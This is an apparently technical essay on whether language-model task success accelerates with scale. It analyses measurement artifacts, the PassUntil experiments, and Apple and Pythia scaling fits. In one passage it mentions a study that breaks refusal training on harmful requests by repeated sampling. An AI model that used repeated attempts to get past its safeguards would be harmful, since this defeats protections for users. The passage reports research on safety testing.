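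In the invented ten-step problem, the exponent is 0.5 and the smallest model succeeds 0.1% of the time, so it will probably score zero out of 100. If we record the zero as half a correct answer, as statisticians often do, F is 1.67 instead of 1.94, and the exponent over the first interval drops to 0.31. If the model happens to get one answer right, that exponent is 0.20. Either way, the exponent then rises towards 0.5, so the law appears to accelerate. If we instead replace the zero with one in a million, the first exponent becomes 1.0 and the law appears to slow down. Leaving the model out is safer, but it omits the part of the curve where people most often suspect a break.

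When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test data, every GPT-3 model scored above chance on both arithmetic tasks, even under exact match. Hu and colleagues built PassUntil, a method that keeps sampling until a success appears.

A few successes are enough to estimate F precisely when the success rate is low. The standard error of F is roughly the relative error of P divided by -log P, and -log P is large when P is small. Ten successes in 100,000 attempts give F to within about 0.03, even though P itself is uncertain by a third. At high success rates, the number of failures limits precision. A model that fails 2 questions out of 100 has an F uncertain by about 0.7, as much as the ten-step problem gains from a fourfold increase in size. Confirming a bend that depends on the best model in a family therefore takes a large test too.

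### Guessing and wrong answer keys

If a model that knows nothing guesses right with probability g, its score is

P' = g + (1 - g)P

Suppose the ten-step problem had four answer choices, so that g is 25%. The six models would score 25%, 27%, 38%, 57%, 74% and 85%. The first two scores are nearly equal, so F starts out nearly flat and then falls more and more steeply. The apparent exponent rises from 0.05 to 0.48, although the true one is 0.5 throughout. Of the distortions discussed here, this one is the easiest to mistake for super-scaling.

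Krajewski and colleagues removed the floor by subtracting the chance score, and Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, estimated it as part of the fit. Both methods work only if the floor is the same for every model. A model that can rule out one of four options and guesses among the rest will be right 33% of the time, and subtracting 25% and rescaling leaves a spurious success rate of 11%. Subtracting too much pushes F up for the small models, which makes the curve look steep at first and shallower later.

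Errors in the answer key have the opposite effect. If a fraction m of the questions have wrong keys and correct answers to them get no credit, the score is (1 - m)P. This adds a constant to -log P, so F flattens as P approaches 1. If one key in ten is wrong, the apparent exponent on the ten-step problem falls from 0.49 to 0.37 across the six models.

Questions that models never learn limit average accuracy, just as wrong answer keys do. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models that answer questions about images, with language components of 1 to 72 billion parameters. It tracked each question across each of five model series, varying model size and image resolution. In 31% of these question-series pairs, accuracy averaged below 20%. For these pairs, the probability of the right option rose by only 0.014 between the quarter of settings that used the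 least compute and the quarter that used the most, compared with 0.239 for questions of intermediate difficulty. If models always got 31% of questions wrong, average accuracy could not exceed 69%, and F could not fall below -1.0, however well they did on the rest.

A fit to the average may not reveal such a ceiling. When Zhao and colleagues fitted error curves to whole groups of questions, the estimated error floor was 1% or less in 72% of the perception groups and 53% of the reasoning groups. Larger models may also solve questions that a 72-billion-parameter model cannot, and if they do, improvement in the average speeds up again.

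### Averaging easy and hard questions

A benchmark score is an average over questions, and the average can accelerate when none of the questions does. Suppose every question obeys the task scaling law with the same exponent α, but the coefficient c varies from question to question according to a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive quantities. If its shape is a and its scale is θ, the mean coefficient is aθ, and the average success rate is

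P = (1 + θN^-α)^-a

The exponential distribution considered earlier is the case in which a is 1. Write x for θN^-α. Taking two logarithms gives F = log a + log log(1 + x), and differentiating gives the local exponent:

α · x / [(1 + x) log(1 + x)]

For small models, x is large and the local exponent is close to zero. As N grows, x shrinks and the local exponent rises steadily toward α. F is therefore concave, which meets the definition of super-scaling.

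Suppose the ten-step problem's coefficient is the mean of such a distribution, with a equal to 0.5, so that many questions are much easier than average and a few are much harder. The six models then score 26%, 36%, 47%, 60%, 73% and 84%. Extending a straight line through the first two values of F gives 70% for the largest model, 14 percentage points too low. The true exponent is 0.5 for every question in every row of the table.

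| Apparent exponent between models (billions of parameters) | 1 to 4 | 4 to 16 | 16 to 64 | 64 to 256 | 256 to 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step problem, measured perfectly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| With four options to guess from | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| With one answer key in ten wrong | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Gamma-distributed coefficients, same mean | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
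| Half the questions with coefficient 0.5, half with 50 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

The last row shows that a mixture need not accelerate throughout. Models first learn to answer the easy half of the questions, progress almost stops near 50%, and then they begin to answer the hard half, so F flattens and then steepens. For any mixture, the average's local exponent never exceeds α. Let u_i be -log P for question i. The local exponent is then α multiplied by the ratio of the success-weighted mean of u_i to -log of the average success rate. The weights favour questions that a model already answers, which have little room for improvement, and the ratio is at most 1 because x log x is convex. Averaging over coefficients can therefore only lower the exponent, and the apparent acceleration is a recovery towards the true value, α.

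Averaging over questions bends the curve in the opposite direction from chaining unequal steps. The easiest questions dominate an average at the start, while the slowest step dominates a chain in the end. A benchmark of multi-step problems involves both averaging and chaining, so the two bends can partly cancel. A straight line for the benchmark therefore does not prove that each question has one.

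Questions in real benchmarks vary enough in difficulty for this to matter. Xu and colleagues, at ByteDance, sampled 100 answers per question from a set of small models and grouped questions whose success rates rose in similar ways. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the groups followed visibly different curves. They explain that a benchmark averages success rates while the scaling law describes the average loss, and that these two means agree only when questions are about equally hard.

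An average can have a shape that none of its members has, and the clearest demonstration comes from repeated attempts. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined Pythia models on 128 competition mathematics problems and several leading models on 159 harmful requests that safety training should make them refuse. On each problem or request, -log of the success rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts k, as the retry formula predicts. When the success rate was averaged over the whole set, its -log fell only as a power of k in most cases.

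The difference comes from problems with tiny success probabilities. The average failure rate after k attempts provably follows a power law with exponent b if the density of the single-attempt success probability p behaves like p^(b-1) near zero and, under mild conditions, only if it does. For example, when the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is 1/(k + 1). Ten attempts then leave 9% of problems unsolved, compared with 0.1% if every problem had a 50% success rate. One model, Llama 3 8B, was an exception. Every harmful request succeeded against it within the sampling budget, so there was no tail of very hard cases, and its curve fell faster than any power law.

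Averaging bends the curve in the opposite direction here from the gamma example. Plotted against log k, the curves for single problems accelerate but their average is straight, because problems improve at different rates and the slowest ones dominate the average at large k. The finding confirms that averaging can change a curve's shape, but it is not direct evidence that averaging makes performance appear to accelerate as models grow.

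In a related approach, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) give every question its own curve. Their paper, *Item Response Scaling Laws*, uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for human examinations. Each model has an ability, which they found to rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Each question has a difficulty and a discrimination, which sets how sharply success depends on ability. The probability of a right answer is a logistic (S-shaped) function of ability minus difficulty, multiplied by discrimination, and the benchmark score is the average of these curves. They fitted the curves to answers to 37,682 multiple-choice questions from 6,612 checkpoints, or saved stages of training, of models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Abilities estimated on the easy half of a benchmark predicted the scaling curve on the hard half, and abilities from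 an easier science test predicted the curve on a harder one.

This is good evidence that differences in difficulty shape benchmark curves. It does not show whether a single question accelerates, because the answer is built into the formula. If ability is linear in log C, the logistic curve for one question is

P = 1 / (1 + KC^-b)

where b is the question's discrimination times the slope of ability, and K depends on its difficulty. This is the log-sigmoid again, and its local exponent rises from zero to b. In item response theory, then, every question shows super-scaling by the definition of Hu and colleagues. The formula also has no term for guessing, although all the questions are multiple choice. On three benchmarks, including HellaSwag, it failed to capture a predictive trend, which Truong and colleagues attribute to questions that are too alike.

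Comparing slopes between benchmarks has the same problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models each benchmark's score as a single S-shaped function of capability, and interprets a steeper slope as a sign that the questions vary less in difficulty. A benchmark of long tasks could therefore look steeper than a benchmark of short ones just because its tasks are more uniform in difficulty.

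### Opposite trends that cancel

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, propose that performance on some questions gets worse with scale before it improves, and that this explains long plateaus. They tested 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions, and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. Performance on the hardest questions fell with scale and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. When one group was improving and the other declining, average performance hardly changed. It began to rise sharply at about 3 × 10^22 training operations, roughly where performance on the easy questions began its second rise. Five other tasks showed the pattern to varying degrees.

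If the score on the easy half of a test goes from 40% to 35% and then 55%, while the score on the hard half goes from 10% to 15% and then 30%, the average stays at 25% and then rises to 42.5%. F is flat and then falls, which looks like acceleration. Unlike the gamma mixture, this example involves departures from the law on individual questions.

They explain the results on hard questions by a distractor, an easier task that models learn first and that leads to the wrong answer. One physics question asks where heat does not flow. On average, models below the takeoff gave a probability of 29% to an option that would be right without the "not", and 18% to the correct one. For the easy questions, they suggest double descent, in which larger networks first overfit and then recover. When asked what is made from cacao seeds, Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters gave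 chocolate probabilities of 37%, 71% and 32%, respectively.

The result depends a good deal on the metric. Wu and Lo score a model by the probability it gives the right option, as a share of the probability it gives all the options. Without that rescaling, the declines disappear on two of the three main tasks. With plain accuracy, scores on the hardest groups drop and then stay near zero instead of recovering. Three tasks without a sudden takeoff show no such pattern.

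The sorting is also circular, because the models below the takeoff define which questions are easy. In four of the six hard examples printed in the paper, the smallest Pythia model gives one option 48% and each of the others 17%, which looks more like a fixed preference than partial knowledge. A question could count as easy because small models happen to favour the right letter, and performance would then fall as that preference faded. The average would still plateau, but we would learn little from it about how abilities develop.

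### What goes on the horizontal axis

A bend can also come from the choice of models and the way we order them. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted their Pythia results on GSM8K with separate terms for parameters N and training tokens D:

-log P = E + AN^-β + BD^-γ

They proved that if developers always divide computation optimally between the two, this reduces to a single power law in C. Any other division adds a penalty, and if that penalty changes from one model to the next, it bends F.

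Suppose E is zero, both exponents are 0.5, and each of the other terms equals 2 for a model with 1 billion parameters. A second model has 4 billion parameters and the same number of training tokens. A third has 16 billion parameters and, after a change of recipe, 16 times the tokens. The values of -log P are 4, 3 and 1, so the success rate rises from 2% to 5% to 37%. The local exponent rises from 0.21 to 0.79 when measured against parameters, but only to 0.26 when measured against computation, which grew 4-fold and then 64-fold. If the developer had never increased the tokens, the third term would have stayed constant, flattening F and hiding any acceleration due to size.

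Some researchers plot task scores against pre-training loss so that they can compare models trained with different recipes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that scores on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam, begin to improve only once the loss drops below a tipping point. The tipping point also appears with two continuous metrics, the Brier score and the probability of the right option, which counts against the idea that coarse scoring causes every jump. But continuous metrics still have a chance floor, since a model that spreads its probability evenly over four options gives the right one 25%.

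Plotting performance against loss also compresses differences in model size. With the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found, cutting the loss by 10% takes a model four times as large. On a task with an exponent of 0.8, about that of three-digit addition in GPT-3, the same fourfold increase can raise success from 5% to 37%. Success then appears to jump within a narrow range of loss, even though the task follows its scaling law in model size. Models with the same loss can also differ in ability. Xu and colleagues found that, at the same training loss, smaller models could beat larger ones on C-Eval, and a constant learning rate gave better results on GSM8K than one that decayed during training.

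Even with a fixed training recipe, chance differences between runs can change the shape of a scaling curve. Berti and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained 200 to 250 small networks at each size on counting and addition. Near the size where performance took off, the runs split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded. The share of successful runs grew smoothly with size, but a curve drawn from one run per size could look either sudden or gradual.

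Pooling many model families reduces the influence of any one run, but it mixes different training recipes. *AI Cartography* (2026) measured how much scaling slopes vary with the benchmark, the contributor and the architecture, and found a standard deviation equal to 94% of the average slope. Berti and colleagues cite an analysis of two leaderboards, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, in which none of twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. This is weak evidence against acceleration within a family, because if each family's curve bent sharply at a different model size, the pooled curve would still be gradual.

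## The PassUntil experiments

The main direct evidence for super-scaling comes from Hu and colleagues, who in 2023 trained a family of small models with a single recipe and measured success rates as low as one in 100,000. The models followed the task scaling law on three tasks but appeared to outgrow it on several others. The first version of the paper reported four such tasks, and a later version, titled *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, reported five out of eight.

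### Sampling until an answer passes

Their method, PassUntil, fixes the number of successes instead of the number of attempts. The model answers each question repeatedly, and a program checks each answer before the model writes the next. Sampling stops once r answers have passed. If that took K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. Harder questions therefore tend to get more attempts. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 to save computation and gave up on a question after 100,000 attempts, or 10,000 for programming problems.

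In a pilot, four open models with 350 million to 1.4 billion parameters attempted two tasks. Emoji Movie involves naming the film that a row of emojis describes, and Date Understanding involves working out a date. With one random sample per question, the models solved none of the 41 emoji questions and at most 2 of the 50 date questions. With 10,000 samples per question, they solved 31 to 39 of the emoji questions and 37 to 46 of the date questions at least once.

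At such low rates, a pass can be luck. The checker accepted an Emoji Movie answer if the film's title appeared anywhere in the text, so a model could pass on *Big* or *Soul* by using a common word, and small models did so about as often as large ones. Hu and colleagues removed nine such questions, which would have set a minimum score, as guessing does on a multiple-choice test. They also removed three date questions that only required copying from the prompt.

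The first version of the paper calls the PassUntil estimate unbiased, meaning correct on average. Its proof defines the score as r divided by the expected value of K, and that ratio is exactly P. But an experiment produces a single K, and the average of 1/K is larger than 1 divided by the average of K. If sampling stops at the first pass and the true success rate is p, then K equals k with probability p(1 - p)^(k-1). Multiplying this by 1/k and summing over all k gives

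E[1/K] = p ln(1/p) / (1 - p)

A true rate of 50% gives an average estimate of 69%, 1% gives 4.7%, and 0.01% gives 0.09%, which is nine times too high. The later version instead calls r/K the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of P that makes the observed K most probable. That is correct, but maximum-likelihood estimates can be biased. *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (Mendo and Hernando, 2008) gives an unbiased alternative, (r - 1)/(K - 1), which needs at least two passes. With r = 1, the only unbiased estimate is 1 if the first answer passes and 0 if it does not, which ignores every later answer.

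This bias cannot explain the reported acceleration. Suppose a task follows the law and each step up in model size halves -log P, giving true success rates of 0.01%, 1%, 10%, 32% and 56%. With r = 1, the estimates would average 0.09%, 4.7%, 26%, 53% and 74%. The apparent exponent would be 19% too high over the first interval but only 6% too high over the last, so the bias makes F slightly too steep and bends it towards sub-scaling.

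Precision is a bigger worry. When sampling stops at the first pass on a hard question, the 95% confidence interval runs from about a fortieth of the estimate to 3.7 times it. Mendo and Hernando show that it takes 17 passes to guarantee, with 90% confidence, an estimate within a factor of 1.5 of the truth. Averaging over many questions reduces the error, but the tasks that accelerated had only 20 questions each.

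The same stopping rule could have served better with a different formula, which comes from van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*. They estimate log P directly and without bias. If the first pass comes on attempt K, the estimate is

-(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(K - 1))

or zero if the first attempt passes. Its variance stays below π²/6 however small P is. Averaged over 20 questions, the standard error would be at most 0.29, which fixes F to within about 0.03 when success rates are near one in 10,000. Unlike the average of P, the average of -log P also follows the law whenever all the questions do so with one exponent.

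### Tasks that followed the law

The seven models had between 36 million and 2.45 billion parameters, not counting the embeddings that turn tokens into lists of numbers. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on 49 billion. Hu and colleagues kept the networks' proportions roughly constant and trained the series twice, once on code alone and once on a mixture of code and text. In both series the final loss followed its scaling law, although the loss of the two largest models spiked during training before returning to the curve.

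They then fitted the task scaling law to the six smaller models and used it to predict the largest model's success rate. The tasks were HumanEval, the set of programming problems that OpenAI used for GPT-4, along with Date Understanding and Emoji Movie. For the last two, the prompt included four worked examples, and on Emoji Movie the model also wrote out its reasoning before answering.

| Task and training data | Actual success rate | Predicted by a straight line in F | Predicted question by question, with help from the loss |
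|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

F fell in a nearly straight line in all four cases. The line's predictions were off by about 9% of the actual rate in three cases and by 21% in the fourth. In three of the four, the largest model did slightly worse than the line predicted, so these tasks show no sign of acceleration.

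The test was not very demanding, because it only required extrapolating from 1.5 to 2.45 billion parameters. For the models trained on code, the HumanEval line rises from 4.4% to 6.5% between those sizes, and the actual rate of 6.0% is about three-quarters of the way between those values. In the mixed series, the largest model made only about half the predicted gain. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cites a suggestion by Stumpf and Porter that a power law is scientifically useful only if it extrapolates over at least two orders of magnitude. This prediction covered a fifth of an order of magnitude in model size, and the entire model family spans less than two.

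The exponents are better evidence for the law. On HumanEval they were 0.29 and 0.30 in the two series. The reducible training loss fell with exponents of 0.15 and 0.17 in computation, or 0.30 and 0.34 in model size, so success at programming improved at about the rate expected from the loss. The exponents on the other two tasks were lower, at 0.13 and 0.17.

The paper's most quoted result, an error of 0.05% on HumanEval, comes from the question-by-question method. Hu and colleagues introduced this method because questions start at different levels and improve at different rates. Small models never solved some of the hardest questions, which left no success rates to fit. For those questions, the researchers used the model's loss on a reference answer. Among questions with both measurements, -log P was roughly proportional to the loss summed over the answer's tokens. They extrapolated each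 question's loss to the largest model, converted it into a success rate and averaged the results.

The constant of proportionality was 0.96 on Date Understanding and 0.22 on HumanEval in the code series. It would be exactly 1 if the reference answer were the only one that passed, which is nearly true when the answer is a date. On a programming problem, a model is far more likely to find some solution than to write the reference program. If the summed loss is 20, the model has about a one in 500 million chance of writing the reference program but a 1.2% chance of solving the problem. HumanEval therefore violates the assumption, used to derive the task scaling law, that a single answer dominates. The law still holds because a constant factor only shifts F.

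The loss-assisted predictions were off by 0.05% and 2.9% on HumanEval, 1.7% on Date Understanding and 19% on Emoji Movie, where the simple line did better. The 0.05% error is the smallest of the four, and such a close match must be partly luck.

Progress on a single question can be very uneven. On one easy HumanEval problem, the six smaller models succeeded 0.4%, 5%, 35%, 36%, 57% and 80% of the time, and the exponent between neighbouring models ranges from 0.04 to 1.67. Each rate is a multiple of 1/1,600 before rounding, which suggests that each model wrote 1,600 answers. In that case, sampling error is too small to explain why the third and fourth models have almost the same success rate, and chance differences between training runs are a likelier cause. PassUntil cannot reduce this noise, because taking more samples from the same models does not remove those differences.

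### Tasks that accelerated

The accelerating curves come from Unnatural In-context Learning, a group of eight tasks in BIG-Bench. Each prompt gives four examples of an unusual transformation, and the model must apply it to a new input. Hu and colleagues used 20 questions per task and allowed up to 100,000 samples per question.

| Task | What the model has to do | Shape of F |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Rewrite 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015! | Concave |
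| Dates with unnatural form | Turn a string like !08!24!1984! into an ordinary date | Concave |
| Identity | Copy a list | Concave |
| Reverse natural content | Reverse a list of letters | Concave |
| 2-digits | Add two numbers joined by a minus sign | Concave, with inverse scaling |
| Dates with unnatural content | Rearrange arbitrary numbers as in Dates | Points missing for the smallest models |
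| Dates with unnatural form and content | Perform the opposite rearrangement | Points missing for the smallest models |
| Reverse to natural content | Reverse a list of letters | Point missing for the smallest model, slight sub-scaling |

The first version of the paper covered only the first four tasks, all of which had concave curves. The later version added four more, of which only 2-digits was concave. It is a poor example of emergence, because a curve near the level of chance can be concave without any ability appearing. The success rate on 2-digits stayed between about 0.6% and 2%, not far from what a model would get by writing plausible numbers at random. Hu and colleagues describe its trend as inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse.

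That leaves four stronger cases. On Dates, the models went from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within a 68-fold range of size. Even a rise from 1% to 90% over that range requires an average exponent of 0.9, compared with 0.13 to 0.30 on the three tasks that followed the law. These tasks therefore improved much faster than the others on average, whether or not their curves bend. The bend is clearest on Dates, where performance improved smoothly from the smallest model upward. The paper calls the other curves "a bit twisty". A curve that twists cannot be concave at every point, so for those tasks "concave" can only describe the overall trend.

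None of the four tasks is a test of multi-step reasoning in the usual sense. The model has to recognise a pattern and then copy, reorder or repunctuate its input. Hu and colleagues suggest that Reverse to natural content showed slight sub-scaling because it takes several steps, which would agree with their theorem about chains. But Reverse natural content also consists of reversing a list of letters, and performance on it accelerated, so the number of steps cannot explain why two such similar tasks scaled differently. With 20 questions and six or seven models, the slight sub-scaling may be noise.

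Each answer is still a chain of tokens, so if success on a single question truly accelerates, success on at least one of its tokens must too. A plausible candidate is the point where the model starts the new pattern, because once it has written "!10!", the rest of a date is mostly copying. Measuring the probability of each token would show where the acceleration occurs.

Using token probabilities would also avoid the limits of sampling. Each of these questions has one correct string, and on Date Understanding the loss on such a string gave the success rate almost directly. In three of the eight tasks, one or both of the smallest models never passed, so Hu and colleagues left those points out. But 100,000 failures on each of 20 questions put the average success rate below about 1.5 in a million, and F above 2.6, with 95% confidence. A fitted curve should stay within that bound, and token probabilities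 could replace the bound with a measurement.

The high end of the curve raises a similar problem. With 20 questions and a stop after one or two passes, a single wrong answer puts F at about -4 and a perfect score makes it minus infinity, so one run cannot produce a value in between. Yet the plot for Dates extends to about -6 and the plot for Identity to about -12.5, which corresponds to four failures in a million attempts. Perhaps only the fitted curves reach that far. If measured points do as well, they depend on extra sampling or on a substitute value for a perfect score. A substitute value could lower the largest models' points by an arbitrary amount and exaggerate the bend.

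Averaging is another possible cause. For these tasks, Hu and colleagues fitted only the average over the 20 questions, reasoning that questions written to test one skill might vary little in difficulty. The later version also draws 100 random resamples of the questions to estimate the error in each average. This resampling captures the effect of having few questions but not the differences between training runs. It also cannot detect a bend caused by averaging, which could be large here. If the coefficients were exponentially distributed, the apparent exponent would be five times as high at a 50% success rate as at 0.1%. Separate curves for the 20 questions, like those the paper gives for HumanEval, would help settle this.

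### The two-circuit fit

Hu and colleagues explain the concave curves by competition between circuits, in which a fast-improving circuit overtakes a slower one. To test this explanation, they fitted a smooth blend of two circuits. If F1 and F2 are the straight lines that the two circuits would follow alone, the blend is

F = w1 F1 + w2 F2, where F_i = log c_i - α_i log N

Each weight w_i is proportional to exp(-F_i), and the two weights add up to 1. The more successful circuit therefore gets more weight, and the curve shifts gradually from one line to the other.

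The blend is an odd description of a network that needs only one working circuit. If one circuit succeeds 15% of the time and the other 47%, the blended success rate is 37%, so the weaker circuit makes the network worse. The blended curve also bends downward around the crossover and slightly upward on either side, whereas the maximum in the paper's theorem is concave throughout.

The blend fitted the measurements more closely than a straight line did, but that was almost guaranteed because it has four adjustable numbers and the line has two. The blend also becomes the straight line when the two circuits are identical, so its best fit can never be worse. Hu and colleagues fitted it to at most seven points per task and set none aside for testing. They acknowledge that they only fitted these tasks and are far from predicting them. They also call their validation of the hypothesis "superficial"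 and say that the underlying mechanism remains unknown.

A fairer comparison would fit both curves to the six smaller models and predict the seventh, the test used for the other three tasks. Another would use the log-sigmoid, which accelerates with only two adjustable numbers. If it fitted as well as the blend, the data would give no reason to assume two circuits. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, systematically varied fitting choices like these and found the results fragile. It also found that many papers omit details needed to replicate them.

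For now, the evidence that the four curves bend is considerably stronger than the evidence for any particular cause. The bend on Dates spans nearly the whole range of success rates, and the estimator is biased against showing it. But the evidence comes from one laboratory and from models less than a fifth the size of the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that first made progress on three-digit addition.

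No independent replication or reanalysis of the accelerating curves appears to have been published as of December 2026. The researchers promised in the first version of the paper to release all the trained models and evaluation scripts, but in the later version they mention only the scripts. The closest follow-up is *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, by Huang, Hu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the original paper. They studied how memorisation and generalisation interact across many model sizes and amounts of training data. Their results on an algorithmic task are relevant to the circuit hypothesis, but they did not repeat the measurements on Dates and the other tasks.

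## Other model families trained at graded sizes

The PassUntil forecasts covered only a 1.6-fold step in model size. Other laboratories have trained larger sets of models at graded sizes, using the same recipe within each set, and have forecast further ahead. OpenAI's 2023 forecast of GPT-4's coding scores spanned at least a thousandfold range of computation. The average improved smoothly, but larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems. OpenAI did not disclose the models' sizes or training data, so outsiders cannot check how straight the scaling line was.

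### Apple's forecasts

The most detailed public evidence comes from Krajewski and colleagues, who released the results of 130 training runs in December 2025. Their largest model has 17.6 billion parameters and trained on 357 billion tokens. The training data was 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematical reasoning. The runs used up to 160 tokens per parameter, but the researchers fitted the law relating task performance to computation, -log P = A C^-α, only to runs with 20 tokens per parameter. To find the chance score on most of the multiple-choice tests, they trained ten tiny models with less than 10^17 operations each and averaged their scores. On SciQ, a science test with four options, the tiny models scored 30%, so correcting for the theoretical 25% instead would have left them with a spurious success rate of 7%.

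They based their forecasts on runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations. The more flexible curve in their comparison was a broken neural scaling law, a power law whose slope may change at a fitted point. The version with one break, which they took from Caballero and colleagues, is

P = a + b C^(-c0) (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(-c1 f)

The score approaches a as computation grows. The gap between the score and a follows a power law whose exponent changes from c0 to c0 + c1 around the break at d, and f sets how gradual the change is.

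The simple law and the broken law each gave the better forecast on six of the twelve benchmarks. The broken law was more accurate on LAMBADA, where a model supplies the last word of a passage (an average error of 0.4 percentage points against 2.6 for the simple law). It was much worse on the easier ARC science test (5.6 against 1.9). With six adjustable numbers instead of two, the broken law can fit the smaller runs more closely and still extrapolate badly.

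A break in this formula does not imply super-scaling. The broken law describes the score itself, and without a break it could not produce the S-shape that the task scaling law already has. The break would count as acceleration only if F also bent downward.

On several benchmarks, F seems to bend the other way, as it would if the answer key contained errors. Krajewski and colleagues added an adjustable ceiling to the simple law, and the fitted ceiling was 90% for PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and 91% for HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most likely ending to a passage. With the ceiling added, the forecast error fell from 1.5 to 0.2 points on PIQA and from 3.0 to 0.8 points on HellaSwag. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the fitted ceiling stayed at 100%.

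### Whether the multi-step benchmarks differ

GSM8K is the clearest multi-step test of the twelve, and both formulas had their largest absolute errors on it, 5.6 points for the simple law and 8.1 for the broken one. The size of the error does not show whether larger models outgrew the law or fell short of it. The fitted coefficients are more informative, but the paper prints those of the simple law under headings that cannot be right. If the two columns are exp(-α) and log A, the exponents agree well with the paper's separate fits in parameters and tokens. The table uses this reading for five benchmarks on which models write their own answers. Its last two columns give values at the biggest budget, 3.8 × 10^22 operations, from curves fitted to all the runs, including the large ones.

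| Benchmark | What the model must produce | Exponent in computation | Operations needed to score 37% | Simple law at the biggest budget | Broken law at the biggest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | The last word of a passage | 0.18 | 1 × 10^19 | 80% | 76% |
| TriviaQA | A fact | 0.21 | 7 × 10^21 | 49% | 45% |
| WebQS | A fact | 0.13 | 3 × 10^23 | 27% | 24% |
| GSM8K | The answer to a word problem | 0.37 | 5 × 10^21 | 62% | 71% |
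| HumanEval | A working program | 0.18 | 2 × 10^22 | 42% | 40% |

GSM8K has the largest exponent of the twelve benchmarks, 0.37 in computation, which is about twice the median. Its scores rise more steeply than TriviaQA's, not just at larger budgets. Models reach 37% on both tests at similar budgets, but between 3 × 10^20 operations and the largest budget, the score given by the simple law rises from 6% to 62% on GSM8K and from 14% to 49% on TriviaQA. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, GSM8K's exponent is equivalent to about 0.75 in model size, close to the 0.8 or more that GPT-3's scores imply for three-digit addition.

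The number of steps does not explain why GSM8K has the highest exponent. Writing a program also takes many correct steps, yet HumanEval has an ordinary exponent, and LBPP, another set of programming problems, has one of the lowest, at 0.14. HellaSwag, which takes a single choice, has the second highest, at 0.29. Multi-step tests do not always require more computation either, since models need less to reach 37% on GSM8K than on either test of facts. The coefficient A on its own is a poor guide to difficulty, because it describes a model trained with one operation and so depends heavily on the exponent. HumanEval also provides a check on the PassUntil experiments, which used different models and data. Its exponent in model size is about 0.35 here, compared with 0.29 and 0.30 there.

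GSM8K is also the only one of the five benchmarks in the table where the broken law ends up above the simple law. The two curves agree to within about a percentage point between 10^21 and 6 × 10^21 operations, but the broken law is 2 points higher at 10^22 and 9 points higher at the biggest budget. A gap of that size could account for the forecast error, so the simple law probably predicted scores that were too low. The broken curve's average exponent rises from 0.39 between 10^21 and 6 × 10^21 operations to 0.54 between there and the biggest budget. Taken at face value, this is a bend towards super-scaling.

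There are several reasons to doubt the bend. It depends on a few very large runs, and a curve with six adjustable parameters can fit noise. The fitted curve also approaches an impossible score of 152%, so it cannot hold far beyond the data. The smaller runs did not reliably predict the bend either, since the broken law gave the worse forecast when fitted to them alone.

Averaging could also contribute, because the Apple law takes the logarithm of the average score, which can bend when questions differ in difficulty. OpenAI instead averaged the logarithms of the pass rates. If each question followed the law and the coefficients were exponentially distributed, the average exponent would rise by a factor of about 1.4 over the same range of scores, as it does on the broken curve. But the exponent would also have to be lower between 5% and 16%, and on the broken curve it is not. Scores on individual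 problems could show whether averaging is responsible.

The simple law's fits cannot show the start of the curve because they exclude runs that scored less than 5 points above chance (2 points for LBPP, whose scores were low throughout). By the fitted law, models reach 5% on GSM8K at about 3 × 10^20 operations. The runs used for forecasting started at 3 × 10^18, so the cutoff removes roughly the first two of the 3.3 orders of magnitude they span. The cutoff could also make the curve look slightly shallower at the start, because runs near 5% stay in the fit only if they happened to score well.

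### The same benchmark on another ladder

Schaeffer and colleagues' single-attempt fit to the Pythia models on GSM8K levels off below 13.5%, which is sub-scaling, whereas the Apple curve is straight or bends slightly towards super-scaling.

The amount of computation cannot explain the difference. The largest Pythia run used 12 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens and 2.16 × 10^22 operations, while one Apple run used 13.4 billion parameters, 268 billion tokens and 2.15 × 10^22 operations. With that much computation, the curves fitted to the Apple runs give a score of 56% or 61%, at least four times the Pythia ceiling. The most likely explanation is training data. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a general collection of text, while a tenth of Apple's data came from a dataset made for mathematical reasoning. Differences in prompts and in how each token was chosen may also have contributed,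 since the Pythia study sampled at random from the model's full distribution.

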